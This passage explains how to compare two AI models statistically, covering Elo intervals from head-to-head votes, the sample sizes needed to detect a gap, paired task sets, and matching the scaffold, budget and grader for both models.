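If both models are still available, a small new test is usually better than these substitutes. About 300 votes comparing A and C directly would give a 95% interval of roughly ±40 Elo points, narrower than the ±63 from the link. If A's true lead is 40 points, about 600 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The result would apply to the people and prompts in the new test, so these should resemble the buyer's intended use.

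When two models are compared on tasks, both should attempt the same ones. Suppose model A would solve 70% of such tasks and model C 60%. If each attempted a different random set, a 10-point gap would be barely statistically significant with about 173 tasks per model. If both attempted the same tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 87 tasks would be enough, because neither model could happen to get a harder set.

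The tester also needs to match the conditions. For *Are open models catching up*, the research company SemiAnalysis ran open and closed models itself and followed other testers' rules wherever it charted its results with theirs. A new test of A and C should likewise use the same scaffold, token budget and grader for both, unless the aim is to compare complete products. Choosing the tasks before seeing any results, as CAISI did, prevents the tester from favoring one model by picking tasks it did well on.
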